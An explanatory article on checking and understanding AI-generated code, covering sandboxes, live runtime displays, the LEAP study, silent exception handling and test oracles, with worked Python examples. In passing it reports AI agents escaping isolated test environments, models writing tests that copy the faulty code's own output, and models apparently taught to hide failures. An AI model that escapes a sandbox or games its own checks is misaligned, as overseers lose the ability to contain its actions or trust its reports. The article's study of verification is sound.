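# Checking and understanding AI-generated outputs: sandboxes, tests, comments and other aids

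## Whether an output is correct and whether it is understood

Generative AI systems produce text, program code, images and data analyses from a request, usually typed in ordinary language. Most of those that write text and code use large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to continue a passage plausibly. A plausible continuation is often correct, but sometimes a summary omits the main finding, a citation points to an article that doesn't exist, or a program runs without an error message but computes the wrong number.

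A person who receives such an output therefore faces two questions: whether it is correct and fit for its purpose, and what it says or does and how it works. Researchers in software engineering and in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, have built many aids for answering them. One is the sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program can run with limited access to files, networks and other systems. Others include tests, explanatory comments, diagrams, links to source passages and a second AI system that reviews the first one's work. Some of these aids mainly help a person check whether the output is right, while others mainly help a person see what it does. The difference matters, and it is easy to mistake one kind of help for the other.

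### Evaluation as the last step of a cycle

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes using a computer system as a three-step cycle in which the user gives an input, the system acts on it, and the user assesses the output and decides what to do next. In older software, the input selects a particular operation, such as deleting a word or drawing a line, and the user can usually tell at a glance whether it happened. With generative AI, the user describes an outcome and leaves the operations to the system. The request "Write me a TODO app" specifies neither the programming language nor the features, and the system may return hundreds of lines of code, none of which the user chose, so assessing the output becomes a separate task.

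Terry and colleagues attach a design objective to each step. The user and the system should agree on what to produce (specification alignment) and on how to produce it (process alignment), and the user should get help in assessing the result, which they call evaluation alignment. They divide this last objective into two levels. Verification support is help in finding out whether an output meets the user's objective. Comprehension support is help in understanding the output: what it says or does, and how it works. For generated code they list four possible aids:

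- comments in the code
- an explanation of the code in plain language
- a diagram of its architecture, meaning its main parts and their connections
- a run of the code in a sandbox, with the result on display

Terry and colleagues do not sort the four aids between the two levels. Which level an aid serves depends on how people use it. Roughly, running the code helps users check whether it is correct, because they can compare the result with what they wanted, while the comments, the explanation and the diagram help users understand the code by describing it. But someone who reads a comment and concludes that the code must be right has used a comprehension aid as if it were a check.

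Research on explainable AI usually aims to explain why a system produced its output, which is different from either level. Knowing that a model wrote a line because similar lines were common in its training data would tell the user little about what the line does and nothing about whether it belongs there.

The problem is older than generative AI. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) calls the distance between what a system displays and what its users need to know to tell whether they have achieved their goal the "gulf of evaluation". For example, someone who wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises, but has only a meter of the current level, must watch the meter and work out the rate in their head. A display of the rate would spare them that effort.

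A user looking at generated code is in a similar position to the person watching the level meter. The screen may show everything that determines whether the program is right, but the user has to work out from the programming instructions whether it does what they asked. Terry and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the Validation Gulf. It widens when the output exceeds the user's expertise, or when its form or volume makes it hard for people to read, as with hundreds of lines that arrive within seconds. They suspect, but do not prove, that no interface could close it completely for sufficiently advanced future systems.

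### Auditing, verifying, validating

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), a paper that grew out of a workshop at Microsoft, describes nearly the same cycle as prompt, response and audit. The audit is the user's systematic review of the response, and a co-audit tool is any tool that helps the user with it. Such a tool may or may not use AI, and it need not be as rigorous as a formal proof. A chat window that only renders mathematical notation legibly is not a co-audit tool, because it doesn't help with a systematic review. A benchmark that scores a whole model is also excluded, because co-audit concerns a particular user's review of a particular output.

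On this account, the auditor looks for any part of the response that does not match the user's intent. Gordon and colleagues allow for three findings. The user may be satisfied, find a mistake, or discover that the intent itself was mistaken and needs revising. The third is easy to overlook, and it is the case where the word "verification" is misleading.

Software engineers have long used "verification" and "validation" for different things. Barry Boehm distinguished them in 1984 with two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* reproduces. The question for validation is "am I building the right product?" and the one for verification is "am I building the product right?" Verification in this sense compares a program with its specification, the statement of what it must do, while validation compares it with what its users need. A program can pass verification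 and fail validation because the specification itself can be wrong.

Terry and colleagues define verification by the user's objectives, so a software engineer would call much of what they describe validation. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, use "validating" for deciding whether generated code matches the programmer's intent. For readers from software engineering, "verification support" covers both of Boehm's questions. Most people who ask an AI system for a short program have no written specification beyond the request itself, so the two questions tend to merge.

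### A function with a false comment

The following Python function is an invented example, modelled on a task from a user study by Ferdowsi and colleagues. The task was to find the most frequent two-letter sequence in a string and resolve ties alphabetically.

```python
def most_common_pair(s):
    # Return the most frequent two-letter sequence in s.
    # Ties are resolved alphabetically.
    counts = {}
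    for i in range(len(s) - 1):
        pair = s[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
    return max(counts, key=counts.get)
```

For each letter in the string, the loop takes that letter and the next one and adds one to the pair's tally in the table `counts`. The last line returns the pair with the highest tally. On the input "tata", the pairs are "ta", "at" and "ta", so the function returns "ta", which is correct.

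On "tatagag" the pairs are "ta", "at", "ta", "ag", "ga" and "ag", so "ta" and "ag" both occur twice. When several entries tie for the highest value, Python's `max` returns the first one in the table, which lists entries in the order the loop added them. The function therefore returns "ta", although the alphabetical rule requires "ag". The second comment is false because no line of the code compares sequences alphabetically.

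Testing one tie at random might not expose the fault. The string "agagtata" also contains a tie between "ag" and "ta", and the function returns the right answer, "ag", but only because "ag" comes first in the string as well as in the alphabet.

Ferdowsi and colleagues gave 17 participants, mostly students, ten minutes and five AI-written suggestions for a programming task, none of them fully correct. Three participants submitted a function that mishandled ties and believed it was right. One of them never ran the code. The other two ran a single suggestion on the input that came with the task and did not notice that two sequences in it had the same count. One of these two said that "reading the comments on what it was doing" was a key reason for choosing that suggestion, which opened with a comment that ties were resolved alphabetically. Three people on one task are too few to estimate how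 often this happens, but the case shows how someone can rely on a comment instead of checking what the code does.

### Is comprehension the stronger requirement?

Terry and colleagues call comprehension "a much stronger requirement than verification", though one worth aiming for where a system rivals or exceeds its user's abilities. The claim could be logical, meaning that anyone who understands an output has also verified it, or practical, meaning only that understanding is usually harder than verifying. Looking at how checking and understanding can combine helps to tell these readings apart.

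A user may neither check the function nor try to understand it, and paste it into a larger program because they trust its comments. This risks over-reliance, which means accepting an output that is wrong. If the user's data never contain a tie, the error does no harm, and the user doesn't learn of it.

A user can check the function without understanding it. A biologist who reads no Python can still run it on a few short strings for which she has worked out the answers by hand. If "tatagag" is among them, she sees "ta" where she expected "ag" and knows that the function is wrong, though not which line causes the error. Similarly, there are mathematical proofs that a computer has checked step by step but that no person has understood as a whole. Checking is also a matter of degree. If the biologist had tried only "tata", she would have verified the function for that one input but might have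 believed that it was correct for every input.

A user may also understand the function without having checked it. Suppose a colleague receives the code without its comments or the original request. She understands every line. She knows that the function counts overlapping pairs and, in a tie, returns the sequence that appeared first, and she could predict its output for any string. But she cannot tell whether "ta" is the right answer for "tatagag", because for some purposes the sequence that appears first is the one wanted. She would need to know the requirement, and she cannot learn it from the code.

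Someone who both checks and understands the function knows the alphabetical rule, knows how `max` handles ties, and sees that the two conflict. That person can also repair the function by replacing the last line with `return min(counts, key=lambda p: (-counts[p], p))`, which returns the most frequent item and breaks ties alphabetically.

The colleague without the requirement shows that understanding an output does not logically imply being able to verify it. Verification also needs an objective to compare the output with, and that objective may not appear in the output. Gordon and colleagues similarly say that their tools give users a better understanding of generated content but do not guarantee that the result is correct. The gap is even wider for written answers. Anyone can understand a sentence that gives the melting point of an alloy, but whether the figure is right depends on the alloy,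 so the reader has to look it up or measure it.

A defender of the logical reading could reply that nobody fully understands a program without knowing what it is for. That is a reasonable use of the word "understands", but it makes the claim true by definition. It also differs from how Terry and colleagues define comprehension support, which concerns the ability to understand the output. And a person can know both what a program does and what it is for without connecting the two. The three participants who missed the tie fault had the alphabetical rule in their task description.

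The practical reading is more plausible. The biologist can run her test strings in a few minutes, while learning to read Python would take her far longer. But verification can be the harder task, even for people who understand much of what they are reading. Terry and colleagues provide some of the evidence themselves. They note that the correctness of arbitrary code is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can settle it for every program. They also cite the computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim about the densest way to pack spheres. Twelve referees examined the proof for four years and concluded that they could not certify it. "Much stronger" is best taken as a rule of thumb for outputs that are quick to try out and slow to read, as a lot of generated code is.

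Correctness and understanding are related in practice, although neither entails the other. A tester who knows how `max` breaks ties will think to try "tatagag", where the alphabetically later sequence comes first, while one who does not may settle on "agagtata", see the right answer and conclude that the function handles ties correctly. Checking an output can also help someone understand it. Ferdowsi and colleagues illustrate their tool with an imaginary biologist who steps through the values in a generated function, finds two sequences with equal counts, and realises that she wants the alphabetically earlier one. Watching the program run showed her what it did and made her state a requirement that she had not yet put into words.

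### Measuring whether people catch errors

Experimenters measure how well people check outputs by giving them a mix of correct and wrong outputs and recording which ones they accept. The error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person rejects. It needs to be paired with the share of correct outputs that the person accepts, because someone who rejects everything detects every error but gets no use out of the AI system. Rejecting or abandoning a correct output is called under-reliance.

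Many people would reach first for overall accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, and it can mislead badly. Let $w$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $d$ the error detection rate and $a$ the share of correct outputs that the person accepts. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-w)\,a + w\,d.$$

If 30 of 100 outputs are wrong, a person who accepts all of them has $a = 1$ and $d = 0$, and scores 70% without catching any errors. The invented figures below compare that person with three others.

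| Checker | Wrong outputs rejected (of 30) | Correct outputs accepted (of 70) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 70 | 70% |
| Suspicious reader | 24 | 46 | 70% |
| Careful tester | 24 | 66 | 90% |
| Rejects everything | 30 | 0 | 30% |

The suspicious reader and the person who accepts everything get the same score, although the suspicious reader stops 24 errors and the other stops none. The distortion grows as AI systems improve. If only 5 outputs in 100 are wrong, a person who accepts everything scores 95%, while the careful tester, with the same two rates as before, scores about 94% despite still stopping four errors in five. Whether checking is preferable depends on how much harm an error does, which overall accuracy does not measure.

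Ferdowsi and colleagues studied whole tasks instead of large sets of outputs. They used video recordings to code whether each participant thought they had succeeded, then compared this with whether the final code was correct. They classed participants as over-reliant if they submitted a wrong solution without recognising the error. A participant who had correctly identified what was wrong with a suggestion but ran out of time while fixing it counted as successful. This separates the ability to see an error from the ability to repair it, which a count of correct solutions would not do.

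Their measure of under-reliance is looser because it counts anyone who was still checking when the ten minutes ended. This happened to three participants in a second task, analyzing a table of dogs, where two of the five suggestions were correct. Someone who is still checking has not yet rejected a correct output. A stricter measure would count only the correct outputs that people rejected or gave up on.

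Confidence is a third measure, most useful alongside the other two because it shows whether people know when they are likely to be wrong. Ferdowsi and colleagues asked participants separately about inputs they had seen and inputs they had not. One group worked in an editor that continuously displayed the values of variables as the program ran, while the other had to press a button to run the code. On the two-letter task, the median member of the button group strongly agreed that the solution was correct on seen inputs and agreed that it was correct on unseen ones. The medians in the continuous-display group were "agree" and "neutral". All three undetected tie faults came from the more confident button group. With eight and nine people in the groups, neither difference in confidence was statistically significant.

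In experiments of this kind, the experimenter fixes the requirement in advance so that the answers can be scored. Outside the laboratory, the requirement is often half-formed, and checking an output may reveal that the intent itself was mistaken. Gordon and colleagues list this among the possible findings of an audit, but an error detection rate does not count it.

### Measuring whether people understand

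Testing comprehension requires different tasks. The simplest is to ask questions about the output, and the best questions are ones the person cannot answer by repeating a comment. Asked "What does the function do in a tie?", they can repeat the false comment above the code. Asked "What does it return for 'tatagag'?", they have to trace the code, as long as they are not allowed to run it.

In a fault-finding task, the experimenter tells people that something is wrong and which requirement is broken, then asks them to locate the fault. For the example function, a correct answer identifies the last line and explains that `max` keeps the first of several equal entries. Such tasks come close to measuring verification, but people don't have to notice the problem themselves. A high score therefore shows that they can diagnose faults, but not whether they would have caught this one unprompted.

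In modification tasks, participants change the code, for example to count three-letter sequences or to return every sequence that shares the highest tally. They have to predict what an edit will do, so the task tests whether they understand the code well enough to work with it. But it also requires general programming skill, and a participant who is allowed to give the request to an AI system can complete it without understanding the code. Experiments on what people understand of AI-written code therefore have to control what help is available during the test. They also need more than a self-rating, because a participant who believes the comment about ties would report understanding the function perfectly well.

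An aid can improve measures of correctness without improving measures of understanding. Ferdowsi and colleagues review earlier research on editors that continuously display runtime values, all of it on human-written code. Some of the studies they cite found that programmers with such a display found more bugs or fixed them faster. Others found no effect on how much programmers learned or how efficiently they came to understand the code. These were separate experiments with different tools and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if programmers can see that a value is wrong without knowing why.

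## Running generated code in a sandbox

Running a program is often the quickest way to find out what it does. Running generated code is risky because it may delete files, use up memory or send data over the network, and the person who asked for it may not have read any of it. A sandbox lets people run such code while keeping it away from the rest of their system.

### The steps of a sandboxed run

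Sandboxes differ in detail, but a run usually goes through these steps:

1. The system copies the code, and any data it needs, into an isolated environment.
2. It sets limits on running time, memory, files and network access.
3. It runs the code on a particular input.
4. It collects the output, any error messages and any side effects, meaning changes that the program made to files or other things outside itself.
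5. It shows these to the user and resets or discards the environment.

The sandbox is often a container, a small virtual machine or a browser runtime. A container packages a program with the files and libraries it needs but shares the core of the host computer's operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system, so it is more strongly isolated from the host. A browser runtime runs the code inside a web page, under the restrictions browsers place on every page.

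*A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (Al Awad, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) describes Talk2Data, a prototype assistant that answers questions about a table. When a user asks for the average delay of one airline's flights, a language model writes a short Python program and the system runs it in a sandbox. The program can use only approved libraries and cannot access the file system, the operating system or the network. The sandbox stops the program if it exceeds time or resource limits. The system returns numbers in a structured format and charts as images, and it turns error messages into explanations that a non-programmer can read.

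*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in Munin, a research assistant that a scientific group can run on its own computers. The sandbox has a fixed set of software and no network connection, and programs can write only to a single scratch directory. These limits apply from the first import statement, because importing a library executes code. If the program fails, a language model tries up to three times to repair it, and the system stops sooner if the same error recurs.

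Code with side effects needs a more complex sandbox. Shell scripts, which are lists of commands for the operating system, exist mainly to create, move and delete files, so a sandbox that blocked all changes to files would make them useless. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) lets a script read the user's real files but sends everything it writes to a separate directory. If the script later reads a file it has changed, it gets the changed copy. ShellVis stacks two of these directories as layers to work out which line did what. Each command writes to the upper layer, and ShellVis then lists the changes, moves them to the lower layer and clears the upper one for the next command.

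Horowitz and Heer's example is a script that sorts photos into folders by year. The user writes a command to move each photo to a folder such as "2022" but forgets to create the folder first. The command instead renames the first photo "2022", and the next photo from that year overwrites it. ShellVis shows the overwriting beside the line that caused it and leaves the original photos unchanged.

### Containing harm and producing evidence

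In the photo example, the sandbox contains the damage and produces evidence about how the script behaves. A sandbox can do either of these well and the other badly. For example, it may securely contain a faulty program while nothing in the output reveals the fault. Running the program directly on a laptop would give much the same evidence, but without protection.

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) tests only how well a sandbox contains code. Its 51 checks cover whether code inside the sandbox can learn about the host system, change protected files, contact outside services or use up resources. On one platform for assessing AI models, the checks largely confirmed that the restrictions worked, but also found exposed settings that the operators needed to review. Rabin and colleagues also report anecdotally that researchers sometimes run untrusted code on personal laptops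 with few or no protections.

Users can also overestimate what a sandbox covers. ShellVis isolates changes to files but not network requests. Horowitz and Heer built their prototype for macOS, where a script that refers to a file by its full path still reaches the real file, so they consider the prototype unfit for general use. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed incidents in which AI agents had reached other organisations' systems from test environments meant to isolate them.

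The two jobs sometimes conflict. Talk2Data's restrictions protect users but make some legitimate programs fail, such as those that need an outside service. Al Awad and colleagues report that the system got 46 of 48 tasks right (95.8%), and they attribute some failures to the restrictions. An error may therefore come from the sandbox rather than the code, and a user who doesn't know this may discard a correct program.

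Isolation can also make results easier to compare between runs. If the photo script had run on the real files, the second run would have started with the files as the first run left them. ShellVis starts every run from the same state, so a user who changes one line and reruns the script can attribute a new result to that change.

### What one run establishes

A run shows only what result the code gave for a particular input in a particular environment. The function from the previous section should return the most frequent two-letter sequence and break ties alphabetically. It is wrong, but it returns the correct answer, "ta", for the input "tata", and the sandbox reports no errors.

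The function returns the wrong sequence for 138 of the 256 four-letter strings made up of the letters a, c, g and t. One is "gatc", in which "ga", "at" and "tc" each occur once. The right answer is "at", but the function returns "ga" because it comes first in the string. The fault doesn't show up with the input "tata" because "ta" occurs twice, so there is no tie.

One wrong result is enough to show that a program is faulty, provided the checker knows what the right result would have been. A correct result rules out much less. Besides the other inputs, it leaves open:

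- live data, which may contain missing values, unexpected formats or far more rows than the sample
- timing, since a program that takes a second on ten rows may take hours on ten million, or fail when two people use it at once
- permissions, since the real system may refuse an action that the sandbox allowed, or allow one that the sandbox refused
- outside services, which the sandbox may have blocked or replaced with a stand-in

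The result also applies only to the version of the code that ran. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems build a task board with a rule that no task could go straight from "not started" to "finished". When they later asked the systems to turn the board into a whiteboard, all three dropped the rule. Testing the rule on the first version would have given good evidence about that version, but not about the whiteboard.

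Sometimes the output alone is not enough to tell whether the code did the right thing. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) concerns scientists who use AI agents to analyse images of tissue. They can run an analysis to see that it executes, but they may have to go back to the images and draw on their knowledge of the tissue to judge whether it suits the specimen. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) points out that a query combining several tables can also run successfully even though the way it joins and sums the data does not match the analysis the user wanted.

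### Errors that raise no alarm

Many programming languages signal trouble with an exception, which interrupts the program when an operation fails. An exception that nobody handles stops the program and displays an error message. Programmers can also write code that catches the exception and decides what to do next. If that code simply carries on as though nothing had happened, programmers say it "swallows" the exception. This invented function does so while computing an average weight:

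```python
def mean_weight(rows):
    total = 0
    for row in rows:
        try:
            total += float(row["weight"])
        except ValueError:
            pass
    return total / len(rows)
```

Suppose the table has three weights, "4.0", "6.0" and "5,0", the last one typed with a decimal comma. Python cannot convert "5,0" to a number and raises a `ValueError`. The function catches the error and skips the row, but still divides the total by three. It returns about 3.33, but the correct mean is 5. Without the `try` and `except` lines, the program would have stopped at the third row, and the user would have known something was wrong.

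The figure 3.33 looks like a plausible weight, and only someone who also looks at the table might notice that this average is lower than every weight in it. Al Awad and colleagues give this kind of error as a reason for restricting what generated code may do, because non-technical users may not detect it. Their sandbox reports exceptions that reach it, but it cannot report those the program has already caught and suppressed.

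Parris (2026) argues in *AIRA* that AI-written code is especially prone to failing quietly. One example is a function that returns the status "ok" whether or not it managed to save the data. He built a scanner that looks for such patterns and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people, matched by programming language and file size. It reported 0.435 severe findings per AI-attributed file and 0.242 per human-written file. The largest gap was in exception handling, with 263 findings in the AI-attributed files and 185 in the human-written ones.

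This is weak evidence for a general tendency. Parris designed the scanner to find the patterns that his hypothesis predicts, and the two sets of files may come from different kinds of software. The scanner can also flag correct code, since a program may be right to continue after a minor failure. In his smaller pilot, the rates for Python were almost equal, with 100 files in each group. He suggests that human raters have taught the models to avoid visible crashes, but he has not tested this by comparing models before and after such training.

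Vir and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the commercial service Lovable each build four complete web applications in four stages, then compared the results with expectations the researchers had written down beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and every system. In the image galleries, all three systems stored a user's favourites by their position in the gallery. The favourites worked until the user reloaded the page, after which they could point to different pictures.

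An application can also display a success message for something it has not done. Vir and colleagues describe a shop that accepts a promotional code and displays "Discount applied!" The program calculates the reduced total but neither saves nor displays it. Users would conclude that the feature works unless they noticed that the total hadn't changed.

Vir and colleagues' tool, FlowCheck, looks for such faults without running the application. The user, or an AI agent, states which action should change which part of the screen or which stored value, and the tool analyses the source code for a path that breaks this rule. It found all 30 faults that the researchers had planted, while the best of three language models found 26. But the planted faults all broke rules that the tool can express, and it could fully check only 11 of the 23 failures that had not been planted. It cannot check anything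 that depends on a live response from an outside service.

### Labels for how far the system checked the code

Since "it works" can mean several things, a system can tell the user what kind of check the code has passed. Munin labels the code it returns as linted, compiled or executed. A linter searches source code for mistakes and suspicious patterns without running it. A compiler translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and for languages such as C++ it also checks that the program uses each type of data consistently.

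| Label in Munin | Used for | An error this check can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linted | R | A missing bracket | A chart that plots the wrong column |
| Compiled | C++ | Text where the program needs a number | A failure that arises only during a run |
| Executed | Python | An exception that stops the program | A wrong formula or a misread unit |

The programming language the user requests determines how the code is checked. Fischer and colleagues chose not to let the model decide whether to run its code, because they expect it to favour the option that takes the least work. Without the labels, a user who receives an R script can't tell that it hasn't been run and may trust it as much as a Python script that has.

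The faulty two-letter function would get the highest label, "executed", because it ran cleanly on "tata". Fischer and colleagues state that an executed script may still select the wrong variable or apply the wrong formula, and they leave the final check to the user. They return the chart with the code because a mislabelled axis or an upside-down trend is easier to notice than a wrong number in a paragraph. This seems sensible, but their evaluation covers answers to questions about scientific literature, so it does not show whether users understand the labels or catch more errors because of them.

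*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a research review, similarly distinguishes "validity", which covers whether code is well formed, compiles or executes, from "functional correctness", which covers whether it produces the right outputs for given inputs and test cases. Some of the studies it reviews treat validity as a precondition for assessing functional correctness.

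### Watching values while the program runs

A program's final result does not show how the program arrived at it. To find out, programmers traditionally add print statements that display a variable at a chosen point, run the program, read the output, then move the statements and repeat. Live programming removes most of this work. The editor runs the program whenever the code changes and shows runtime values, the values that variables and expressions take during the run, beside the lines that produced them.

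For the two-letter function and the input "tatagag", such a display would show the table of counts growing as follows:

| Pair just read | Counts after this step |
|---|---|
| ta | ta 1 |
| at | ta 1, at 1 |
| ta | ta 2, at 1 |
| ag | ta 2, at 1, ag 1 |
| ga | ta 2, at 1, ag 1, ga 1 |
| ag | ta 2, at 1, ag 2, ga 1 |

This helps readers understand the code, because they can follow the loop without working out each step in their head. It also helps them check the code. The last row shows a tie between "ta" and "ag", and a user who remembers the alphabetical rule can see that the function should return "ag". In `mean_weight`, the display would show that the total stays at 10 when the program reaches the third row.

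But the display shows only what happens on the input the user chose. On "tata", the final counts are two for "ta" and one for "at", so the user can't see how the function handles a tie.

How the code handles its variables also affects how easily users can check it. Participants in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) inspected intermediate variables to check AI-written analyses. Sometimes the code had overwritten a variable, so they could see only its final state, or had computed the answer in one step, leaving no intermediate variables to inspect. One participant in this position said, "I guess I would need to trust in this case."

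### The LEAP study

The three undetected tie faults described in the previous section come from an experiment with LEAP, a Python editor that shows live runtime values alongside a panel of AI suggestions. Ferdowsi and colleagues built it to test whether the display helps people judge generated code. They used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then the largest publicly available model for writing code. Eight of the 17 participants had the live display, while the other nine had a run button and had to add print statements to see intermediate values.

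In the data task, participants used the table of dogs to compute statistics for different sizes of dog and fill in missing values. The AI's suggestions were fixed, as in the two-letter task, so everyone got code of the same quality. In a third task, participants could prompt the AI freely.

Only participants without live values misjudged the suggestions. Three over-relied on them in the two-letter task, and three under-relied on them in the data task. One participant did both, so the six failures came from five people.

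| | Live values (8 people) | Run button (9 people) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a faulty solution, two-letter task | 0 | 3 | .206 |
| Still checking at the time limit, data task | 0 | 3 | .206 |
| Median share of time in suggestion panel, two-letter task | 25% | 37% | .14 |
| Median share of time in suggestion panel, data task | 14% | 30% | .02 |

The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this extreme if the display made no difference. For the failures it is easy to work out. If three failures fall at random among 17 people, the probability that all three land in the group of nine is

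$$\frac{9}{17}\times\frac{8}{16}\times\frac{7}{15}\approx 0.124.$$

The probability that all three are in the group of eight is about 0.082, and the two probabilities add up to 0.206. By convention, researchers call a result significant when this total is below 0.05. With groups this small and no failures among the users of live values, at least five of the nine others would have had to fail a single task to reach that threshold.

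Five of the nine failed at least one task, compared with none of the eight. The same calculation, counting people instead of failures, gives *p* ≈ .03. Ferdowsi and colleagues do not report this test, and it calls for caution because it combines two kinds of failure and was chosen after the results were known. Still, it suggests that the pattern is worth testing on more people.

The participants' actions suggest a plausible reason for the difference. The live display let five of its eight users find the tie fault by noticing equal counts among the intermediate values. In the button group, only one of the five people who recognised the fault found it that way. On the data task, one member of the button group ran several suggestions without adding print statements, so the editor displayed the output of only one. Another added a print statement to each suggestion and lost track of which had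 looked promising.

Users of live values also spent less of their time in the suggestion panel, where people read the suggestions before trying them. The difference was significant on the data task. Panel time is only a rough measure of reading, since people could also read the code after inserting it in the editor, and reading less does not necessarily mean checking better. Both groups started running the code sooner on the data task than on the two-letter task. Participants explained that the data task used unfamiliar library functions, which they found hard to understand by reading.

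According to the abstract, live programming can reduce over-reliance, under-reliance and, for certain types of tasks, the mental effort of checking. The claim about effort has better support. On the data task, users of the live display gave significantly better ratings for mental demand, effort, frustration and their own performance. The clearest difference was in frustration (*p* = .0004), which everyone in the live group rated lower than anyone in the other group did. Only this difference would remain significant after a strict correction for testing five ratings. On the two-letter task, none of the ratings differed significantly.

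The claim about reliance is a reasonable hypothesis, since all the failures were in one group and the recordings show how they happened. But the study doesn't establish it, so "found" in the abstract is too strong. The display also did little to help people who had seen the fault but didn't know how to fix it. On the two-letter task, the median time was almost four minutes longer with live values than with the run button, though this difference was not significant either. Excluding people who submitted wrong solutions, the live group was ten seconds faster.

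### Live values and execution records since LEAP

The closest studies of 2025 and 2026 do not repeat this comparison. Horowitz and Heer asked seven people with at least a year of shell experience to try ShellVis on four tasks. One task began with a faulty script of the kind an AI assistant might write, which deletes users' directories and goes wrong when the list of names contains a blank line. All seven found the tool helpful, and they reported feeling safer and more confident. The study had no comparison group, and Horowitz and Heer expect that recruiting through social media favoured people sympathetic to the idea. Greater confidence is also ambiguous, because in the LEAP study the more confident group was the one that missed the tie fault.

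*From Watching to Steering* (2026) examines coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps, rather than single functions. Its 20 participants answered multiple-choice questions about ten records of real agent sessions, shown either as the plain log of the coding tool OpenCode or in a visual display called VibeTrace. The study concludes that VibeTrace helped people follow what the agent had done, and find errors and their causes, more quickly and accurately. However, participants who are asked where an error lies know that there may be one, so the result is more about comprehension and diagnosis than about catching errors unprompted.

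*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) tested whether runtime records help a language model, rather than a person, repair programs that ran but returned a result that a test rejected. The researchers either showed the model a record of the failed run or let it write a new program from scratch, at the same cost. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that make heavy use of libraries, the model succeeded in 26.7% of cases with the record and 22.4% when starting over. On the competition problems of LiveCodeBench, it succeeded in 4.9% with the record and 6.5% when starting over.

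The proposed explanation is that models misunderstand competition problems more often than they implement them badly. In those cases, a record of the run shows only that the code correctly carries out a wrong idea. People may face the same limit. A user who has forgotten the alphabetical rule could watch every value in the two-letter function and notice nothing wrong.

### Running an application without reading its code

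Many people now build software without looking at the code. They describe what they want, try out the result and ask for changes, a practice the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding" in February 2025. Running the program is their main check, and often their only one.

In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) studied 100 students who used Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce or extend small web applications on a platform that hid the code from them. The students could test each version and write further prompts, and a human grader scored the final application. Success correlated with scores on a test of computer science knowledge (*r* = .39) and with writing skill (*r* = .29). Squaring these correlations shows that, on its own, computer science knowledge accounts for about 15% of the variation in results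 and writing skill for about 8%.

So students who knew more about programming tended to get better results even where nobody could read the program. They may have tested their applications more thoroughly, written more precise prompts, or made better guesses about the cause of a problem. The final scores combine all of these, so they do not show how often students detected errors. The study also measured skills that the students already had, so it cannot show that teaching someone computer science would improve their results.

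Thorgeirsson and colleagues gave the students a working sample application to explore, and the platform showed them how many of its features they had tried. The students could compare their own version with the sample, button by button. Most people who build software this way have no sample, so they have to imagine the correct behaviour and think of when it might fail, such as when someone reloads the page in the image gallery.

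Less is known about people with no programming background. *Vibe coding* (2025) analysed about eight and a half hours of video of people building software this way and judged expertise in programming and AI essential for doing so successfully. None of the videos featured a non-programmer, so the study cannot show how non-programmers test an application or what they miss.

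## Tests, specifications and machine-checked proofs

People who try out a program by hand have to judge each result themselves, and after every change to the code they have to start again. A test records the judgement so that a computer can repeat it. It consists of an input, the result the program ought to give, and a comparison of that result with the one it does give. In Python, a test can be a single assertion, a line of code that states a condition and stops the program if the condition is false:

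```python
assert most_common_pair("tata") == "ta"
```

This test runs the faulty two-letter function from the earlier sections, which should break ties alphabetically but returns whichever tied sequence appears first. It passes because "tata" contains no tie. A test that requires "ag" for "tatagag" would fail.

Tests are easy to repeat, so programmers keep old ones, called regression tests, and run them again whenever the code changes. The AI systems that Vir and colleagues studied dropped the task board's rule about finished tasks, and a regression test could have caught this at once.

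### Where the expected result comes from

Software engineers call whatever supplies the expected result a test oracle. For a seven-letter string, a person can work out the result by hand. But people often write a program because they don't know the answer, and then they have nothing to compare its output with. This is called the oracle problem. Testers get around it by using a slower but simpler program for the same task, an older version they trust, or a few special cases with known answers. With any of these methods, they still need to know what the program is for.

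An AI system can write dozens of tests in seconds, including the expected results, but it may take those results from the code being tested. Suppose a model runs the faulty function on "tatagag", gets "ta", and records "ta" as the expected result. The test will pass until someone repairs the function.

Even when a model derives the expected results from the request, as it should, it may misread the request in the same way it did when writing the code. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the request is for a function that accepts two sequences of lowercase letters joined by one underscore, such as "aa_bb", and rejects everything else. A language model wrote three versions of the function and three tests. Version A wrongly accepts a capital letter at the start, version B wrongly accepts more than two sequences,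 and version C is correct. Tests 1 and 2 expect results that contradict the request.

| | Test 1 (wrong) | Test 2 (wrong) | Test 3 (right) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (wrong) | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
| Version B (wrong) | fail | pass | pass | 2 |
| Version C (right) | fail | fail | pass | 1 |

Ranking the versions by the number of tests they pass would put version A first and the correct one last. One example can't show how often this happens, but it explains why agreement between a model's code and its own tests is weak evidence that the code is correct. Fakhoury and colleagues make the same objection to CodeT, an earlier method that prefers code that passes many generated tests and prefers tests that many versions of the code pass. They argue that a user has no more reason to trust the code CodeT selects than code straight from the model.

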